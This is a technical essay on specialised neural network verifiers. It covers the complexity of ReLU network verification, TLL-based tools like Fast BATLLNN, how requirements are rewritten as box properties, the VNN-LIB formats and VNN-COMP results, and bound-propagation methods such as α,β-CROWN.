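# Specialised neural network verifiers: giving up generality for speed

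## What a verifier decides, and where its task can be narrowed

Neural network verification means proving that a network's outputs stay within stated limits for every input in a given set. The set is usually infinite, so testing can only sample it, while a verifier analyses the whole set at once and ideally produces either a proof or an input that breaks the limits. Researchers have tried verifiers on image classifiers, prototype collision-avoidance software for aircraft, and controllers for taxiing and braking.

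Most verifiers accept many architectures and many kinds of requirement. A specialised verifier accepts only one architecture, one simple class of requirement, or both, and its designers exploit that restriction to make it faster. In *Fast BATLLNN*, Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry (2021) describe their tool as trading generality for execution time, and call this approach relatively uncommon. How much speed this can gain depends on what makes the general problem hard.

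### The question and its two verdicts

Work on specialised verifiers mostly concerns ReLU networks. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. With one hidden layer, the whole network computes

f(x) = W₂ · max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights and b₁ and b₂ are vectors of constants. Deeper networks repeat the inner step. Because max(0, ·) has only two straight pieces, f is a continuous piecewise linear function: the input space falls into finitely many flat-sided regions, and on each region f is a single linear function (constant term included).

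A verification problem consists of a network f, a set P of inputs and a set Q of allowed outputs. The verifier must decide whether f(x) is in Q for every x in P. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) takes both sets to be polyhedra, meaning sets described by finitely many linear inequalities.

An early and widely used example is ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks take in data about the aircraft and a nearby intruder and output a score for each possible advisory. One requirement checked in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold if the intruder is distant and much slower. Here P contains the situations with a distant, much slower intruder, and Q contains all outputs in which that score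 is below the threshold.

The requirement either holds or is violated. A "violated" verdict normally comes with a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it, but a "holds" verdict has no such quick check. Many papers write SAT and UNSAT instead, and the meanings vary between papers. Katz and colleagues use SAT to mean that the solver found a violating input, while Ferlez and colleagues use it to mean that the requirement holds.

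A verifier is sound if it never reports that a violated requirement holds. It is complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. Either property is easy to achieve without the other. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and a program that tries a thousand random inputs and then reports "holds" is complete. Many useful tools are sound but incomplete. They compute an overestimate of the range of outputs, report "holds" if the overestimate fits inside Q, and otherwise return "unknown".

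Soundness also depends on the arithmetic. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that networks usually run in finite-precision floating-point numbers, while solvers often treat them as functions of exact real numbers. A proof about the real-valued function can therefore fail for the deployed program near the boundary of Q.

### Why the general problem is hard

On a single linear region, finding the largest value of an output is a linear program, which algorithms can solve in time polynomial in its size. The full problem is hard because there can be so many regions. Each ReLU unit is either on (its weighted sum plus constant is positive) or off (its output is zero). Simple bounds on the inputs may settle the state of many units for the whole of P, but if k units remain undecided, there are up to 2^k combinations to consider. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLU units each,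 and 2^300 is about 10^90. General-purpose verifiers avoid listing all the cases, mostly by branch and bound, which splits a problem only where the bounds fail to decide it.

Katz and colleagues argued that no algorithm is likely to avoid this growth entirely, because the search for a violating input is NP-complete. This means that a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and that every other problem with that property can be translated into this one. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in both halves of the original proof, so the claim still holds.

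The hard half of the proof turns a logical formula into a network. The formula is an instance of 3SAT, the problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three terms each. Sälzer and Lange use this example:

(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃)

The network gets one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and small groups of units do the logic:

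- "not X" becomes 1 − x.
- A clause with terms a, b and c becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c). This is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0.
- "And" becomes a plain sum of the clause values.

The input (0, 1, 1, 0) makes all three clauses true and gives an output of 3. The input (1, 0, 1, 0) makes the second clause false and gives an output of 2. So a verifier that can decide whether the output ever reaches 3 can also decide whether the formula has a solution.

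There is a catch, which is that inputs are real numbers. Set every input to one half and each clause comes out as 1, whatever the formula says. The construction therefore needs an extra piece that forces each input to be exactly 0 or 1. The piece that Katz and colleagues used lets one half through. Sälzer and Lange replace it with

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, and they require this value to be zero for every input.

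Verification is hard even for shallow networks and simple requirements. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), by Sälzer and Lange, showed that it is hard for networks with one hidden layer, and the 2022 version uses a single output and an interval for each input. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends the hardness result to cases that require only that one output stay below a fixed number.

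*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) builds a network from a formula with m clauses, using one hidden layer and four ReLU units per clause. Over inputs between 0 and 1, the network's largest output is exactly (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. The requirement that the output never exceed m/3 − 1/6 therefore holds exactly when the formula has no solution. So a tool that accepts only shallow networks, interval inputs and a single output threshold must still solve an NP-hard problem, unless it restricts something else.

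### What the hardness result leaves open

NP-completeness concerns the worst case as problems grow. An NP-complete problem can still have easy subclasses, and most of its practical instances can be easy.

In the encodings above, each logical variable uses one network input, so hard formulas need many inputs. Restricting a verifier to networks with a fixed number of inputs can limit how many on/off patterns it must consider. A hidden layer of n units cuts a d-dimensional input space with n hyperplanes, which create at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) regions, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For 100 units, the bound is 5,051 regions with two inputs and about 79 million with five. With 100 or more inputs, it reaches 2^100, or about 10^30, which is no better than listing every on/off pattern.

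Froese and colleagues extend this counting to deeper networks. Their algorithm lists every region and solves linear programs on each, in time about n^((L−1)d) multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the problem's description, where n is the width, d the number of inputs and L the number of layers, of which L − 1 are hidden. This is polynomial time for fixed depth and fixed input dimension, though the exponent gets large quickly. They also prove that no method can do essentially better in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (roughly, that 3SAT takes exponential time). A second easy subclass follows from the work of Sälzer and Lange. If the number of ReLU units is bounded by a constant, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any number of inputs, because a verifier can try every on/off pattern.

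Typical instances can need far fewer case splits than the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved the threshold requirement on "clear of conflict" for 41 of the ACAS Xu networks with about 1.5 million case splits in total, or roughly 37,000 per network, compared with a worst case of 10^90. This still took about 110 hours of computing, and the verifier timed out on four more networks. Tools have improved a lot since then, and Manino (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference*, lists a competition benchmark with 138 million parameters. The worst case is therefore a poor guide to how a given verifier will perform on a given network, and the only way to find out is to run it.

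Soltanalian examined mathematically whether small disturbances of the weights would eliminate the hard cases, by adding random noise to every weight and constant of a network chosen by an adversary. Even then, no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time on all such networks, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently. Because the adversary still chooses the starting network, the theorem does not show how hard it is to verify networks trained on real data. Soltanalian also names several conditions under which fast exact algorithms remain possible, including few inputs, few undecided units and special architectures, which a specialised verifier can exploit.

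### Three things a designer can narrow

The first way to narrow the task is to restrict the network's architecture. At the extreme, a network without any ReLU units computes one linear function, and the standard verification questions about it are linear programs, as *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes. Such a network is too weak for most uses. A two-level lattice (TLL) network is a ReLU network that computes the maximum of several minima of linear functions, and it can represent any function that a ReLU network can. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* gives a verification algorithm for TLL networks that is polynomial in the number of units when the input dimension is fixed, and exponential in the input dimension. However, for some deep networks, the equivalent TLL network is exponentially larger, so a running time that is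 polynomial in its size can be exponential in the size of the original network.

A designer can also shrink the input set. Katz and colleagues checked one ACAS Xu network for local robustness, that is, whether its advisory stays the same when each input moves by at most δ from a given point. At one of their points, the same solver took 14,560 seconds to complete the proof for δ = 0.1 and 6 seconds for δ = 0.01. In a small enough neighbourhood, every ReLU unit may stay in one state, and then the problem is a linear program again. The proof for the smaller neighbourhood also covers much less, so the two times are not directly comparable.

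The last part of the task that can be narrowed is the output requirement. A box property asks only that each output stay within its own fixed interval, so a verifier can check the outputs one at a time, whereas a requirement on a weighted sum of several outputs means considering them together. Ferlez and colleagues found that for TLL networks, moving from such sums to box properties halves the crucial exponent in their worst-case bound. Their tool restricts both the output property and the architecture, but it accepts any convex polytope as the input set.

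### Why the time for one check matters

If a verifier runs once, before a product ships, a wait of some hours may be acceptable. But many uses require many checks, and running 10,000 of them takes about a week at one minute each, compared with 17 minutes at a tenth of a second each.

Control problems involve numbers of that order. A controller's output changes the state of the machine, and the new state becomes the next input, so safety must be proved for the whole sequence. One way to do this is to divide the possible states into small cells and verify each one. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports about 125 GPU-hours to cover all cells of a braking system with one-step checks, and about 374 with three-step checks. The paper acknowledges that faster tools would help, but places more emphasis on a better strategy for the closed loop.

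Training is the other source of repeated checks. For example, a Lyapunov function assigns each state of a system a number that falls as the system runs, which proves that the system settles down. To learn one as a neural network, researchers alternate between training a candidate and verifying it, adding each round's counterexamples to the training data. *Hyperlyve* (2026) describes a sound and complete verifier for such a loop and lists shorter rounds as one of its advantages. The verifier also returns many counterexamples per round, where some competing approaches return one. The total time depends on the number of rounds as well as the time per check. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) removes the separate verification step by building the guarantee into the training objective. FOSSIL, the tool it is compared with, often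 needs many rounds, each with up to 1,000 passes of training.

### VNN-COMP and its file formats

The main public comparison of verifiers is VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which has taken place every year since 2020. Each test instance consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit. The network is in ONNX, a common file format for trained models, and the requirement is in VNN-LIB, a format that lists constraints on the inputs and outputs. These constraints describe a violation of the requirement, so "unsatisfiable" means that the requirement holds.

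*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 competition awarded 10 points for a correct verdict, deducted 150 for a wrong one, and gave no bonus for speed within the time limit. These rules favour breadth, which a specialised tool lacks by design. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) records that Fast BATLLNN could compete on only one benchmark that year, the one made of TLL networks.

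## Writing the requirement in a form a fast verifier accepts

A specialised verifier may not accept a requirement that most general-purpose tools handle easily. For instance, Fast BATLLNN accepts only box properties. Before comparing running times, a user needs to know which class the requirement belongs to and how hard it would be to rewrite it in a simpler one.

### The ladder of requirements

Let y₀, y₁ and so on be the outputs of the network f for an input x. The table lists the classes roughly from simplest to most demanding.

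| Class | What must be true for every x in P | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Box | aₖ ≤ yₖ ≤ bₖ for each output k | A steering command stays between −30 and 30 degrees |
| Half-space | c₀y₀ + c₁y₁ + … ≤ d | One score never exceeds another: y₁ − y₀ ≤ 0 |
| Polytope | Several half-space constraints, all at once | Local robustness |
| "Or" combination | At least one of several polytopes contains the outputs | The system never gives a certain advisory |
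| Several inputs or networks | A constraint linking f(x) to f(x′), or f(x) to g(x) | A retrained network stays close to the old one |

The limits of a box may be infinite, so a single threshold on one output is also a box property. Physical limits on actuators are usually box properties, because each motor or valve has its own range. For a network with only one output, a half-space property is an upper or lower limit, so a box-only tool can handle it too. One example is the TLL benchmark at VNN-COMP, which Ladner and colleagues describe as having networks with one output and a randomly chosen threshold.

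Local robustness is different because it compares outputs. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so its answer stays at class c exactly when y_c − yⱼ > 0 for every other class j. With 100 classes that makes 99 half-spaces. A verifier can check them one at a time, and the requirement holds if all 99 hold. (Some specialised methods handle only this requirement, using a limit on how fast the outputs can change.)

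An "or" combination does not come apart in this way, since different inputs may satisfy different alternatives. ACAS Xu shows how close the classes can be. Its networks score five advisories, which MathWorks lists as clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Three similar-sounding requirements then belong to three classes:

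- "The score for clear of conflict stays below a threshold" is a box property.
- "The system always advises clear of conflict" is a polytope, because that score must be lower than each of the other four.
- "The system never advises clear of conflict" is an "or" combination, because at least one of the other four scores must be lower, and it need not always be the same one.

Ladner and colleagues include a larger example from object detection. The requirement holds if, under every allowed disturbance of the image, at least one of the network's many candidate detections still identifies the right object with enough confidence.

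### What boxes lose

Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1, and two outputs:

y₀ = 2 + x

y₁ = y₀ − 0.5

The requirement is that y₀ be greater than y₁. It holds everywhere, by a margin of 0.5. But the exact ranges of y₀ and y₁ are [2, 3] and [1.5, 2.5], which overlap, so the ranges alone don't rule out y₀ = 2.1 together with y₁ = 2.4. The network never produces that pair because its two outputs rise together, but a box doesn't represent this relationship. Better bounds would not help, since these are already exact.

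Splitting the input range does help. With three equal pieces, a box property proves the requirement on each:

| Range of x | Range of y₀ | Range of y₁ | Box property that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 2.00 to 2.33 | 1.50 to 1.83 | y₀ ≥ 2.0 and y₁ ≤ 1.9 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 2.33 to 2.67 | 1.83 to 2.17 | y₀ ≥ 2.3 and y₁ ≤ 2.2 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 2.67 to 3.00 | 2.17 to 2.50 | y₀ ≥ 2.6 and y₁ ≤ 2.5 |

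Two equal pieces would not quite be enough. On the lower half, y₀ is at least 2 and y₁ is at most 2, which proves only that y₀ is at least as large as y₁, not that it is larger. In this example each piece must be narrower than the margin, so a margin of 0.01 would take more than 100 pieces. If the margin shrinks to zero somewhere, the splitting may never finish.

The user also has to choose the numbers in the last column, and a bad choice produces misleading verdicts. If a verifier checks y₀ ≥ 2.3 on the whole range, it correctly reports a violation at x = 0, but y₀ is still 0.5 above y₁ there, so that input is not a counterexample to the original requirement. If the verifier returns "holds" on every piece, the original requirement holds too. If it returns "violated" on any piece, the user should test the returned input against the original requirement and perhaps split again.

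The number of pieces needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. If the average of n inputs, each between 0 and 1, replaces x in the example, the output ranges stay the same. But cutting every input into three now gives 3ⁿ pieces, which is 243 for five inputs and 59,049 for ten. Choosing the boxes more cleverly cannot avoid exponential growth. A box proves the requirement only if its average side length is below 0.5, so its volume must be less than 0.5ⁿ. Covering the whole input set therefore takes more than 2ⁿ boxes.

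Ferlez and colleagues consider the restriction to boxes milder than the one to TLL networks, because a user can apply box checks adaptively to more complicated requirements. That seems right for networks with two or three inputs and a comfortable margin. With ten inputs, the extra checks could easily cancel a speedup of several hundred times.

### Adding the comparison as an output

Another repair is to make the network compute the comparison itself, by adding an output y₂ = y₀ − y₁ and requiring it to be positive. In the example, y₂ is 0.5 for every x, so one check on one interval is enough, with no splitting.

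For an ordinary ReLU network, this adds almost no computation. The last layer is linear, so the outputs are Wh + b, where h holds the values of the last hidden layer. The new output needs one more row in W, equal to the first row minus the second, and one more constant in b. In general, a half-space property with coefficients c needs the row cᵀW and the constant cᵀb. The number of ReLU units does not change. Local robustness for ten classes takes nine such rows, which can replace the original ten.

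The verifier needs to bound the difference as a single quantity. Subtracting the separate ranges of y₀ and y₁ gives [−0.5, 1.5], which, like the overlapping boxes, doesn't show which output is larger.

The network can also compute "and" and "or". If each condition has the form "this quantity is positive", an "or" of them becomes a maximum and an "and" becomes a minimum. A ReLU network can compute both, because max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a). Ladner and colleagues describe a new tool, Agate, that merges the network and the whole requirement into one model in roughly this way. This rewriting turns every class in the table down to "or" combinations into a threshold on a single output. It adds a few ReLU units, which may lead to extra case splits.

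So a general-purpose verifier loses little by accepting only thresholds. The restriction matters more for a TLL network, because the fast method applies only if the modified network is also a TLL network. Each output of a TLL network has its own N local linear functions. At any given input, y₀ equals one of its N functions and y₁ equals one of its own N, so their difference is one of N² possible differences. The new output may need all N² as local linear functions, which is 4,096 for N = 64.

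This can cancel all the speed gained by the box restriction. In the worst-case analysis by Ferlez and colleagues, the dominant factor in the running time of a box check is about Nⁿ for n inputs, against about N²ⁿ for the earlier algorithm that handles half-spaces directly. Replacing N with N² in the first expression gives the second. With two inputs and N = 64, the factor rises from about 4,000 to about 17 million. These are upper limits. Many of the pairs may never occur together in the input set, and leaving them out makes the network smaller, but someone first has to identify them.

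Subtracting an output is the computationally demanding step, because the minus sign turns a maximum of minima into a minimum of maxima. Combining outputs without subtracting any of them can require little extra computation. For example, the requirement "y₀ ≥ a or y₁ ≥ b" is equivalent to max(y₀ − a, y₁ − b) ≥ 0, and that maximum is already in TLL form, with at most twice as many local linear functions and twice as many minima.

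A designer who knows the requirement before training can sometimes avoid the problem. The networks in safeNLP, a VNN-COMP benchmark on classifying sentences, have two outputs, one for the positive class and one for the negative. The requirement is that every input in a given box be classified as positive, and checking it means comparing the two outputs. A network trained to output only the difference between the two scores would make the same decisions, and the requirement would be a single threshold on that output. This is harder with more classes, because the correct class determines which scores must be compared.

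### The direction of the question

A box can appear in a requirement in two ways, and the easy case is when it contains the allowed outputs. Each output must then stay in its own interval for every x, so a verifier can check the outputs one at a time. Ferlez and colleagues split a box property with m outputs into 2m checks, one for each upper or lower limit.

Suppose instead that the box contains the forbidden outputs. The verifier must then check whether any single x puts all outputs in the box at once, so checking each output separately is not enough. In the example above, let the unsafe box be y₀ ≤ 2.2 and y₁ ≥ 2.3. The first condition is true when x ≤ 0.2 and the second when x ≥ 0.8. Each output can enter its unsafe interval, but no x puts both there, so the requirement holds.

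In the SAT ReLU benchmark at VNN-COMP, two conditions that are easy to meet separately can be hard to meet together. Ladner and colleagues explain that its networks encode random 3SAT formulas, and that an input violates the requirement if the first output is at least 1 and the second is at most 0. The first condition means that the formula is true, and the second that every input value is exactly 0 or 1. Any input made up of 0s and 1s meets the second condition, and input values of one half can meet the first, but meeting both requires finding an assignment that satisfies the formula.

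Separate checks are still of some use here, because the requirement holds if even one output can never enter its unsafe interval. They also give a complete answer when the network has a single output and P is convex. Since f is continuous, the output's range is then an unbroken interval, so the output avoids [a, b] exactly when it is always below a or always above b, each of which is a box property.

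Ferlez and colleagues note that most of the literature puts the unsafe outputs in a polytope, whereas they put the safe outputs in a box. Tools built on the more common convention may need 2m runs to check one box property. Fast BATLLNN would need changes to handle an unsafe box with several outputs, which Ferlez and colleagues expect to be fairly straightforward but left for later work.

A user can usually tell the two cases apart from the VNN-LIB file. Since the file describes a violation, a box of allowed outputs appears as an "or" of conditions: y₀ is too low, y₀ is too high, y₁ is too low, and so on. If the file joins conditions on several outputs with "and", it describes an unsafe box. Local robustness also appears as an "or", with one condition for each incorrect class, but each condition compares two outputs.

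### The shape of the input set

A specialised verifier can accept a wider range of input sets than a general-purpose one. Fast BATLLNN accepts any convex polytope, but Ferlez and colleagues found that some of the general-purpose verifiers in their comparison accept only boxes, so they used the box [−2, 2]ⁿ in all their experiments. The loader in NNV, a general-purpose verifier from Vanderbilt University, similarly turns a VNN-LIB file into lower bounds, upper bounds and a property, according to NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support*.

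Many requirements need only a box of inputs. Local robustness uses a box when each input may change by at most δ, and the ACAS Xu requirement about a much slower intruder gives each aircraft's speed its own range. But "the intruder is slower than our aircraft", with no fixed speeds, compares two inputs, so it defines a half-space. If a tool accepts only boxes, the user can enclose the true input set in a larger box. If the requirement holds on the box, it also holds on the original set. A counterexample counts only if it lies in the original set; otherwise the result is inconclusive.

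Polytopes can also greatly reduce the number of pieces the splitting method needs. The example with the average of n inputs required more than 2ⁿ boxes. If the tool accepts polytopes, three pieces are enough for any n: the inputs whose average is at most 1/3, those with an average between 1/3 and 2/3, and the rest. The table above gives the output ranges on each piece. Splitting will rarely work this well on real networks, because the best direction for the cuts varies from one linear region to the next and the user does not know it in advance.

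### Requirements on several inputs or networks

The last class in the table concerns more than one run of a network. Common examples are:

- Monotonicity: if x′ equals x except that one chosen input is larger, then f(x′) ≥ f(x).
- Global robustness: if x and x′ are at most δ apart, then f(x) and f(x′) are at most ε apart, wherever x lies in P.
- Equivalence: f(x) and g(x) are at most ε apart, where g might be a retrained version of f or a compressed one with less precise weights.

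Local robustness also compares two input points in a sense, but one is fixed and the user already knows its output. In global robustness both can vary, which doubles the number of input variables, a problem for any method whose running time is exponential in that number. Equivalence keeps the number of input variables unchanged but subtracts one network from another, so for two TLL networks it again produces the N² pairs.

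Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB could describe only one network with one input array and one output array. To compare networks, users first merged them into a single ONNX file, then wrote the requirement as an ordinary constraint on the merged network's outputs. Roy and colleagues object that the verifier then no longer checks the files that will run, and that it cannot easily reuse bounds from one copy of a network for another.

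*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, December 2025) announced a successor. A requirement in the new format can name several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and can also constrain values in hidden layers. The user can mark two networks as "equal-to", meaning that both are the same file, or "isomorphic-to", meaning that they have the same structure but possibly different weights. Monotonicity and global robustness requirements would use "equal-to", while a comparison of a network with its retrained version would use "isomorphic-to". Roy and colleagues expect verifiers to save a lot of computation by using these labels to share bounds, but their paper reports no timings.

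The new version also makes explicit some assumptions that used to be implicit. Every input and output has a declared number type, such as 32-bit floating point. A user who declares the type "real" instead lets the verifier calculate with exact real numbers and accepts the risk of doing so.

A verifier can now report its limits, which may be the most useful change for narrow tools. Daggitt's announcement mentions named subsets of the language for verifiers that support only part of it, and a standard command for reporting what a tool can handle. Roy and colleagues give the example of a tool that declares it accepts only single networks. A specialised verifier can therefore adopt the format without supporting all of it.

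VNN-COMP 2026 gave a first indication of how many tools can handle the larger requirements. Every benchmark in the main track was available in both versions of the format, and Ladner and colleagues report that tools fell back on version 1.0 when they met something unfamiliar. Two benchmarks about ACAS Xu networks existed only in version 2.0, with 50 instances each:

| Benchmark | Tools that scored, out of 13 | Instances solved by each scoring tool |
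|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two ACAS Xu networks with the same structure | 4 | 50, 40, 38, 32 |
| Monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks | 5 | 50, 50, 50, 50, 47 |

On the ordinary ACAS Xu benchmark, 12 of the 13 tools scored. The gap probably reflects software support more than difficulty, since teams could choose their benchmarks and the format was only months old. Either way, for a user in 2026, a requirement that compares networks rules out most general-purpose verifiers as well as the specialised ones.

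In the comparison of two networks, the best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 46 requirements and found counterexamples to the other four. On the monotonicity benchmark, four tools found a counterexample in all 50 instances. None of its requirements held, so the benchmark measured only how well tools find violations.

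## Setting up a general-purpose verifier as the baseline

A claimed speedup is a ratio, so it depends as much on the baseline as on the specialised verifier. Most of the general-purpose verifiers worth using as a baseline in 2026 share one design. Ladner and colleagues report that the best performers at VNN-COMP combine linear bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound. The winner, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and had also won the year before.

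A function small enough to work out by hand shows how the method works:

f(x) = min(x, 2 − x), for x between 0 and 3

It rises from 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then falls to −1 at x = 3, so its true range is [−1, 1]. As a ReLU network with one unit, it is

f(x) = x − max(0, 2x − 2)

The unit is off below x = 1 and on above it.

### Interval bounds

The simplest form of bound propagation carries one interval per unit through the network. If the inputs to a linear layer Wx + b lie between l and u, its outputs lie between

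W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. A ReLU unit then turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. All this takes roughly twice the arithmetic of running the network once.

For the example, the steps are:

- 2x − 2 lies in [−2, 4].
- The unit's output lies in [0, 4].
- f(x) lies in [0 − 4, 3 − 0] = [−4, 3].

The result is sound but more than three times as wide as the true range. To reach −4, x would have to be 0 while the unit's output was 4, but the output is 4 only when x = 3. Intervals don't record how the two terms are related, just as boxes don't record how outputs are related.

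Cutting the input range into pieces reduces the error:

| Equal pieces | Width of each | Combined bounds on f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | [−4, 3] |
| 3 | 1 | [−2, 2] |
| 6 | 0.5 | [−1.5, 1.5] |
| 30 | 0.1 | [−1.1, 1.1] |

The pieces can differ in size. Suppose the requirement is f(x) ≤ 1.5. The upper bound over the whole range is 3, so the verifier cuts the range at 1.5. The left half has an upper bound of 1.5, which meets the requirement. The right half has an upper bound of 2, so the verifier cuts it at 2.25 and gets bounds of 1.25 and 0.5, which completes the proof with three pieces. This is the simplest form of branch and bound. The method would never finish for the requirement f(x) ≤ 1, even though it also holds, because the piece just to the right of x = 1 always has an upper bound slightly above 1.

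Agate ran essentially this method at VNN-COMP 2026, alongside a simple search for counterexamples. It proved 254 requirements in the regular track, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Agate is an early implementation, so its use of intervals explains only part of that gap.

### Two lines for each unit

The remedy is to keep x in the formula for as long as possible. Let z be the value entering a ReLU unit. If its bounds are both negative or both positive, the unit is simply 0 or z. If l < 0 < u, the unit is undecided, and the verifier encloses it between two straight lines:

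αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through the origin, with a slope α that the verifier can set.

In the example, l = −2 and u = 4, so the upper line works out as 4x/3 and the lower one as α(2x − 2). Substituting them gives

f(x) ≥ x − 4x/3 = −x/3 ≥ −1

f(x) ≤ x − α(2x − 2) = (1 − 2α)x + 2α

The lower bound is exact. The upper bound over the whole range depends on the slope α. It is 3 for α = 0, 2 for α = 1, and 1 for α = ½, which is also exact. A common rule of thumb sets α to 1 when u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise, which here would give an upper bound of 2. The tool's α-CROWN component instead adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, for the hidden layers and the output together. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the optimiser can stop at any point without losing soundness.

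For a deeper network, the verifier starts from the output and works backwards. It replaces each undecided unit by its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the unit's coefficient, until only the inputs remain. The maximum of the resulting linear function over the input box is easy to find, because it occurs with each input at one end of its interval. The lines for each layer depend on bounds on the values entering it, so the verifier repeats the backward pass for every hidden layer. This takes more computation than using intervals, but it doesn't need a linear programming solver.

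SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen entered at VNN-COMP 2026 as a deliberately minimal baseline, does no splitting. It first searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradient, then tries linear bounds, with and without optimised slopes. It found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. These numbers exaggerate the difference, because SuperSimple took part in fewer benchmarks (17 rather than 24) and ran without a GPU. Still, a simple search seems to find counterexamples for most violated requirements, and more complex methods matter mainly for proofs.

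### Splitting on units

A verifier can also split an undecided unit into "on" and "off" cases instead of cutting the input range. In the example, f(x) = x when the unit is off and 2 − x when it is on, so no approximation remains. But the verifier must also apply the constraint x ≥ 1 in the "on" case. Otherwise, it bounds 2 − x over the whole range and gets an upper bound of 2 again.

The method called β-CROWN works this condition into the bound. When the unit is on, 2x − 2 is at least zero, so adding any positive multiple of it can only raise the right-hand side:

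f(x) ≤ 2 − x + β(2x − 2), for any β ≥ 0

With β = ½ the terms in x cancel and the bound is 1. The verifier can optimise β by gradient steps, as it does α. A linear programming solver could also do this for each case, but gradient steps suit a GPU much better.

Most of the later improvements reduce the number of cases. α,β-CROWN adds cutting planes, extra constraints that exclude combinations of values the relaxation allows but the network cannot produce. For smaller networks, it can also hand the problem to a mixed integer programming solver, which represents each unit's state with a 0 or 1 variable. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe an addition called Clip-and-Verify, which discards parts of a subproblem that the bounds have already settled. According to its developers, it cut problem size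 and running time by more than half when they verified neural Lyapunov functions. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, borrows a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of on and off states proves impossible, the tool records the reason and skips other cases that would fail for the same reason.

### When to split inputs and when to split units

Splitting input ranges works well when a network has few inputs. A narrower input range tightens the bounds on every unit at once, whatever the size of the network. Cutting each of six inputs into ten pieces makes a million boxes, and a GPU can process thousands of boxes at a time, so splitting usually takes little compute for networks with two to six inputs. The safeNLP sentence classifiers have 30 inputs, and cutting each into ten pieces would make 10³⁰ boxes.

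Several VNN-COMP benchmarks fall in the easy range:

| Benchmark | Inputs that vary | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| TLL networks | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million |
| Safety certificates for controllers (cersyve) | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller (LinearizeNN) | 4 | 203,000 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million |

The image generators are a good illustration, because their networks are huge but only five numbers control the picture.

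An image classifier for the CIFAR-100 dataset, by contrast, has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of one colour value in one pixel changes almost nothing, so the verifier splits units instead. This works best with small disturbances and networks trained for robustness. Even then, when Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 local robustness problems, using six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, about 5% of the runs timed out after 1,000 seconds. For one network, 14% did.

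Some tools can split both inputs and units. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs for small problems and units for larger ReLU networks. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits both at once. Specialised verifiers often target controllers with few inputs, so anyone comparing against one should check that the general tool is splitting inputs. A configuration written for image classifiers may split units instead, which could make the baseline much slower than necessary.

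### Why minima and maxima are awkward

Optimised linear bounds gave the exact range of one minimum. They stop being exact as soon as a maximum sits on top of two minima:

g(x) = max( min(x, 2 − x), min(x − 2, 4 − x) ), for x between 0 and 4

The graph is two tents side by side, each of height 1, and the true range is [0, 1]. Three ReLU units are enough to compute the function, one for each minimum and one for the maximum.

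| Method | Bounds on g |
|---|---|
| Intervals | [−6, 8] |
| Linear bounds with the best slopes | [−1, 1.25] |
| The same, after one cut at x = 2 | [0, 1] |

The lower bound fails because the verifier must bound each minimum from below with a straight line. The best such lines are −x/2 and x/2 − 2, and both equal −1 at x = 2, where g is 0. After the cut, one tent is at least as high as the other throughout each half. The bounds then determine the state of the unit that compares them, and each half reduces to the first example.

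A real TLL network repeats this on a larger scale. With 64 local linear functions and 64 selector sets, it can contain up to 64 × 63 pairwise minima followed by 63 pairwise maxima, for a total of 4,095 comparisons in 12 levels. A comparison stays undecided whenever its two sides cross somewhere in the input set, and the errors from each level carry into the next.

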